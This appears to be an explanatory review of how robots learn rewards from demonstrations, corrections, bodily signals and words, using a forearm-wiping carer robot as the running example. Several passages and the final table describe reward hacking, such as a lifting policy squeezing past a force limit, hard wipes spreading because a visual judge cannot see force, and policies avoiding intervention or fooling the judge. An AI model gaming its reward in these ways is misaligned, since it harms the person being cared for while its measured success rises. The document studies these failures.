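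Better wording cannot help Robometer judge how hard the robot presses on the woman's forearm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss failures that depend on contact forces until they become visible. Hard pressing sometimes visibly dents the skin or shifts the arm. But in the drawer experiments, Robometer received eight frames from a 300-step attempt, so a brief dent could fall between two frames.

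Suppose that light and hard wipes look the same to the judge, so both earn 0.64 when they clean the arm, while failures earn 0.18. Before training, the robot cleans the arm with a light wipe in 10 per cent of attempts and with a hard wipe in another 10 per cent, and fails in the rest. With β at 0.5, the reweighting formula predicts that training will raise each kind of successful wipe to about 19 per cent. Hard wipes are still as common as light ones, but the woman gets them almost twice as often as before. The measured success rate also almost doubles, so the training looks like a success.

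Hard wipes would gain more if they left the arm looking slightly cleaner. If their reward were 0.70 instead of 0.64 and β were 0.1, they would make up 63 per cent of attempts after training, and light wipes 34 per cent. The opposite could happen if pressing hard visibly moved the arm and the reward model gave those attempts a lower score.

### More lifting, more squeezing

A simulated lifting experiment comes closest to testing this. *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (Ma, 2026) had a gripper lift rigid boxes and checked whether the force on either finger exceeded 8 newtons. The policy first imitated recordings and then practised inside a learned model that predicted the results of its actions. The next table gives the results for the version without touch sensors, averaged over four sets of test conditions.

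| | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the box | 32% | 65% |
| Exceeded 8 newtons | 23% | 75% |
| Lifted it without exceeding 8 newtons | 13% | 11% |

Practice doubled the number of lifts but did not increase the number within the force limit. Touch sensors did not prevent this. With them, lifts rose from 29 to 62 per cent and violations from 35 to 76 per cent.

This is a clear case of success rising along with excessive force, but the reward did not come from a visual reward model. It was a formula based on predicted height and force, and it even included a force penalty:

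penalty = ½ × sum over both fingers of [(force − 8)/8]²

The penalty applies only above 8 newtons. At 9 newtons on each finger it is about 0.016 points, while lifting the box the full ten centimetres earns 1 point. A policy could therefore score higher by squeezing a little too hard if that kept the box from slipping. Ma does not identify a single cause, and some of the increase may have come from the final lowering, which followed a fixed script, since a policy that has already dropped the box cannot squeeze it during that step.

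Controllers that adjusted the grip directly from measured force did much better, lifting the box within the limit in 62 to 69 per cent of trials. Their upward movement was partly or wholly scripted, so they had less to learn. Even so, the result suggests that using measured force to control the grip works better than relying on a small penalty during training.

No published experiment appears to have trained a robot against a camera-based reward model and compared its contact forces before and after. Researchers could start with the same check as in the drawer task. A robot with a force sensor would wipe a padded dummy arm a few hundred times, and Robometer would score the videos. If hard wipes scored above the attempts they compete with, the rule would predict more of them after training. Researchers would need the sensor's readings to label the hard wipes, whereas people can label wrong-drawer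 failures by watching the videos.

If hard wipes became more common, re-rendering would not help, because returning objects to their places does not change how the wipe looks. The reward would have to include force. TaRL's reward model receives touch data, but its software first removes the absolute size of the force. Signals from the woman's body could add information about her comfort, though a robot might learn to suppress those signals without pressing more gently. It would be simpler to display the measured force in the videos that people judge, much as the 2017 team drew lines to show depth. The judges could then tell a light wipe from a hard one, but they would still have to ask the woman which she prefers.

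## What each kind of feedback leaves undetermined

When a robot shows the woman a light wipe and a firm one and asks which she prefers, she chooses between two options. She also chooses when she demonstrates a wipe, pushes the arm away or asks for a gentler touch, although nobody lists the alternatives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this observation to describe many kinds of feedback in one mathematical framework. Researchers can use the framework to work out what a robot could learn from each kind of feedback, and what would stay unclear however much of it the robot received.

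### Feedback as a choice

For each kind of feedback, an engineer has to specify the options the person could have chosen and which robot movement each option stands for. The framework then applies the noisily rational choice model, which the research on pushes also uses:

probability of choosing an option = exp(β × its reward) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

An option's reward is the reward of the movement it stands for. Because the sum covers all the options, the same act can mean different things depending on what else the person could have done. A choice is evidence of a person's preferences only to the extent that people with other preferences would have chosen differently.

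- A demonstration is a choice from all the movements the person could have shown, and each movement stands for itself.
- A push is a choice from all the pushes she could have given. Each stands for the robot's planned path, bent in the direction of the push.
- A sentence is a choice from all the sentences the robot allows for. Each usually stands for every movement that fits it, with all of them equally likely.
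- A bodily reaction has only two options, to react or not to react.

The last entry extends the work of Jeon and colleagues, who do not discuss bodily signals. The closest feedback they cover is a person rewarding or punishing a robot. In their model, a reward stands for what the robot did, and a punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. An error-related potential fits this description fairly well because it is also a response to something unexpected. But it is involuntary, so it is doubtful whether a model of rational choice applies.

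A robot can rule out silly interpretations of an instruction by considering what else the speaker could have said. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said that instead.

### Three forces for one forearm

Suppose the robot has narrowed the woman's preferred force to 3, 6 or 12 newtons and assigns each the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each force by the likelihood of the feedback if she wanted that force, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The likelihoods in the table are made up. In the third and fourth rows, the robot is wiping at 6 newtons when she responds.

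| Feedback | Likelihood if she wants 3, 6 or 12 N | Probability of 3, 6 and 12 N afterwards | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, camera only | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | all three |
| Demonstration, sensor reads 6 N | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 44%, 44%, 11% | 3 and 6 |
| She pushes the arm up | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 6 and 12 |
| Her brain signals an error | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 43%, 14%, 43% | 3 and 12 |
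| She says "gently, please" | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 46%, 46%, 8% | 3 and 6 |

The camera recording leaves the probabilities unchanged because all three wipes look the same. A force sensor rules out little more than the firmest wipe, because people press harder than they mean to with their own hands. A reading of 6 newtons could come from someone who wants 6 or someone who wants 3.

The push seems to settle which force she wants only because the list contains a single force below 6 newtons. If the robot had been wiping at 12 newtons, she would have pushed it away whether she wanted 3 or 6, so the push would not have shown which. The robot also has to consider force as a possible reason for the push.

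The brain signal leaves the most awkward tie, between a lighter wipe and a firmer one, because it has no direction.

Repeating the same feedback does not break a tie. If she says "gently" ten times, the robot becomes almost certain that she does not want 12 newtons, but 3 and 6 remain equally likely.

### Options the person never had

The engineer may be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she has not noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

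The same can happen with the forearm. Suppose the woman wants 3 newtons but has to demonstrate with a stiff leader arm that cannot press that lightly. The robot assumes that she could have shown 3, 6 or 12 newtons. Let the reward fall by one point for every 3 newtons between a wipe and the force she wants, with β at 1. The choice formula then gives these probabilities for 3, 6 and 12 newtons:

| What she could really do | What she shows | Correct conclusion | Robot's conclusion |
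|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 12 N | 6 N | 47%, 47%, 6% | 25%, 64%, 11% |
| 12 or 20 N | 12 N | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4%, 9%, 87% |

In the second row, anyone who wanted 3, 6 or 12 newtons would have picked 12 over 20, so her choice is no evidence about which of the three she wants. The robot still assigns an 87 per cent probability to her wanting the firmest wipe on its list. She picked the lighter of two bad options, but the one she picked was the worst of the options the robot was considering.

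Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated worlds where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options. The typical loss was zero, because the robot often chose the same route anyway. The average loss was 0.23 in cases like the first row and 2.06 in cases like the second, where a few very large losses raised the average.

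They suggest that engineers should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That would hardly help here, because adding 20 newtons to the robot's list lowers its confidence in the firmest wipe only from 87 to 86 per cent. The robot needs to account for the two lighter wipes being unavailable to her.

The feedback a person can give depends on the equipment and on their body. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares guiding a robot by hand, by joystick and by gesture, notes that hand guidance requires a user who can comfortably move the robot's arm. A robot carer that assumes its user could have pushed it to correct it will interpret her stillness as approval, even if she cannot lift her hand.

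Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably saw no correction that would have been good enough. In their simulations, a robot that took this into account learned more from the same feedback. However, it did worse if the simulated person had not chosen the kind of feedback carefully. A person who speaks because she cannot push the robot has not chosen the kind of feedback either.

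### When a second kind of feedback helps

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods. A second kind of feedback helps most when it separates preferences that the first leaves equally likely. In the forearm example, the brain signal leaves 3 and 12 newtons equally likely, and "gently" leaves 3 and 6 equally likely. Together they give 67 per cent for 3 newtons, 22 for 6 and 11 for 12. Combining "gently" with the demonstration that uses a force sensor gives 49 per cent for 3 newtons, 49 for 6 and 2 for 12, because both leave 3 and 6 equally likely.

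Words and demonstrations often complement each other. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who says only "stay away" and demonstrates a path that bends around a laptop. A language model compares this path with the shortest one and completes the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction, and training penalises the reward model if its score changes when any of the other numbers change. The method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. However, the 19 numbers are all positions and angles, so if the person said "gently", the language model could not mark force as relevant because none of the numbers measures it.

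The robot can also use words to guide the person. Demonstrations that vary are as ambiguous as corrections that vary, since people may be indifferent or may not have been paying attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about, for instance "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot.

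*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) combines three kinds of feedback without giving the robot a list of features. The software makes slightly altered copies of the path the person demonstrated, and a neural network learns to score the original above the copies. The network also learns to score a corrected stretch of movement above the one it replaced, and to rank whole movements in the person's order. The software trains three such networks at the same time. When they rank two movements differently, the robot can prompt the person to compare them.

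Fifteen people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to a table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each person used four learning methods and gave each method six pieces of feedback. The combined method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. It came significantly closer to the ideal movement than all three other methods at keeping away from the person, and than two of the three at the other tasks. Participants also rated it the best learner, though this may be partly because it took about ten minutes to train and use, while two of the other methods took over 15.

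The methods compared in the user study also used different algorithms, so the study does not show that the mixture of feedback caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from a simulation in which Mehta and Losey gave their own method one, two or three kinds of feedback, again with six pieces in total. It did best with all three. But the simulated people knew exactly what they wanted and gave feedback designed to achieve it, so they made none of the systematic errors that real people make when they press on something.

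Other comparisons found less benefit from combining kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and trained a separate reward model on each. Averaging the six models matched the best single kind in one simulated walking task, but did no better than the average single kind in another. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the kinds worked better than combining all six. Descriptions did best overall, but the software computed them from the true reward, which a person could not do.

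Wang and Fitzgerald found a similar result with real corrections. Their model combined how people corrected a robot with when they stepped in, but it was not significantly better than the best single source at inferring the goal or predicting the next correction.

The order of feedback may also matter. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for refining its estimate. A carer could first demonstrate the strokes, and the woman could then compare wipes of different force on her own arm.

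### When both kinds share a fault

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent once the preference is fixed. Suppose an operator who cannot feel the contact demonstrates a wipe at 12 newtons, then takes over during practice and presses at 12 again. The robot treats the operator as reliable and assigns each reading a likelihood of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7 if the woman wants 3, 6 or 12 newtons respectively. The probability it gives to her wanting 12 newtons is 70 per cent after the demonstration and 91 per cent after the takeover, although the second reading only repeats the first mistake.

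Mehta and Losey show a similar failure in a simulation with 500 artificial users. An earlier method learned from one demonstration and ten preferences, using a fixed list of features. When the list was complete, the earlier method did better than Mehta and Losey's. When one of the three relevant features was missing, it got worse as the users gave more preferences, because it explained every answer with the other two. The robot used the same incomplete list to interpret both kinds of feedback.

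Letting the robot add features does not necessarily solve this. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that revises its features after people correct it in words. With corrections and demonstrations from real users, it kept performing well after it had learned what they wanted, while the comparison methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

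A consistent error is hard to detect from the feedback itself. Merker and colleagues' robot asks questions when demonstrations vary, so if a woman always pressed too hard by the same amount, her demonstrations would appear clear. Mehta and Losey's network would learn to score her wipe above a slightly lighter one, even though she would prefer the lighter one. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that people can be persistently biased, giving the example of somebody who cannot reach across a table and so never demonstrates the whole movement. They suggest checking one kind of feedback against another, since this person could still compare two movements that reach across.

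Comparing two of the robot's wipes is also a promising approach to the forearm, because the woman does not produce the force herself. Ngui and colleagues, whose method lets people move objects instead of the robot's arm, suggest that a person could show how much a preference matters to her by moving an object only until the robot's behaviour becomes acceptable. With a slider for force, the woman could mark the lightest and firmest wipes she would accept.

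### The four kinds side by side

In the table, (o) marks something researchers have observed in an experiment, and (i) marks an inference from how the method works. Few of the observations come from experiments in which a robot wiped a person.

| | Demonstration | Push or takeover | Bodily signal | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Little without a force sensor (i) | A direction, if the robot considers force (i) | That it may be wrong, but not in which direction (i) | A direction and a body part, seldom an amount (o) |
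| Timing | The pace of the movement (o) | When the person objects (o) | When something surprises her (o) | Faster or slower, but rarely where (i) |
| Comfort | What she does, which may differ from what she likes (o) | Only what bothers her enough to act (i) | Arousal or surprise, which can have other causes (o) | What she notices and can name (i) |
| Safety | Examples of safe force, but no limit (i) | A warning after contact has begun (i) | An alarm that misses some errors and invents others (o) | A report of pain, if she feels it and can speak in time (i) |
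| Main specification gap | The robot copies a style its user does not want (o) | The robot credits the change to the wrong feature (o) | The most efficient setting is not the most comfortable (o) | "Gentler" changes the speed instead of the force (o) |
| Form of reward hacking | Matching the recorded path while pressing harder (i) | Avoiding intervention without doing the task (o, simulated) | Keeping still or distracting her (i) | Satisfying a visual judge with the wrong object (o) |
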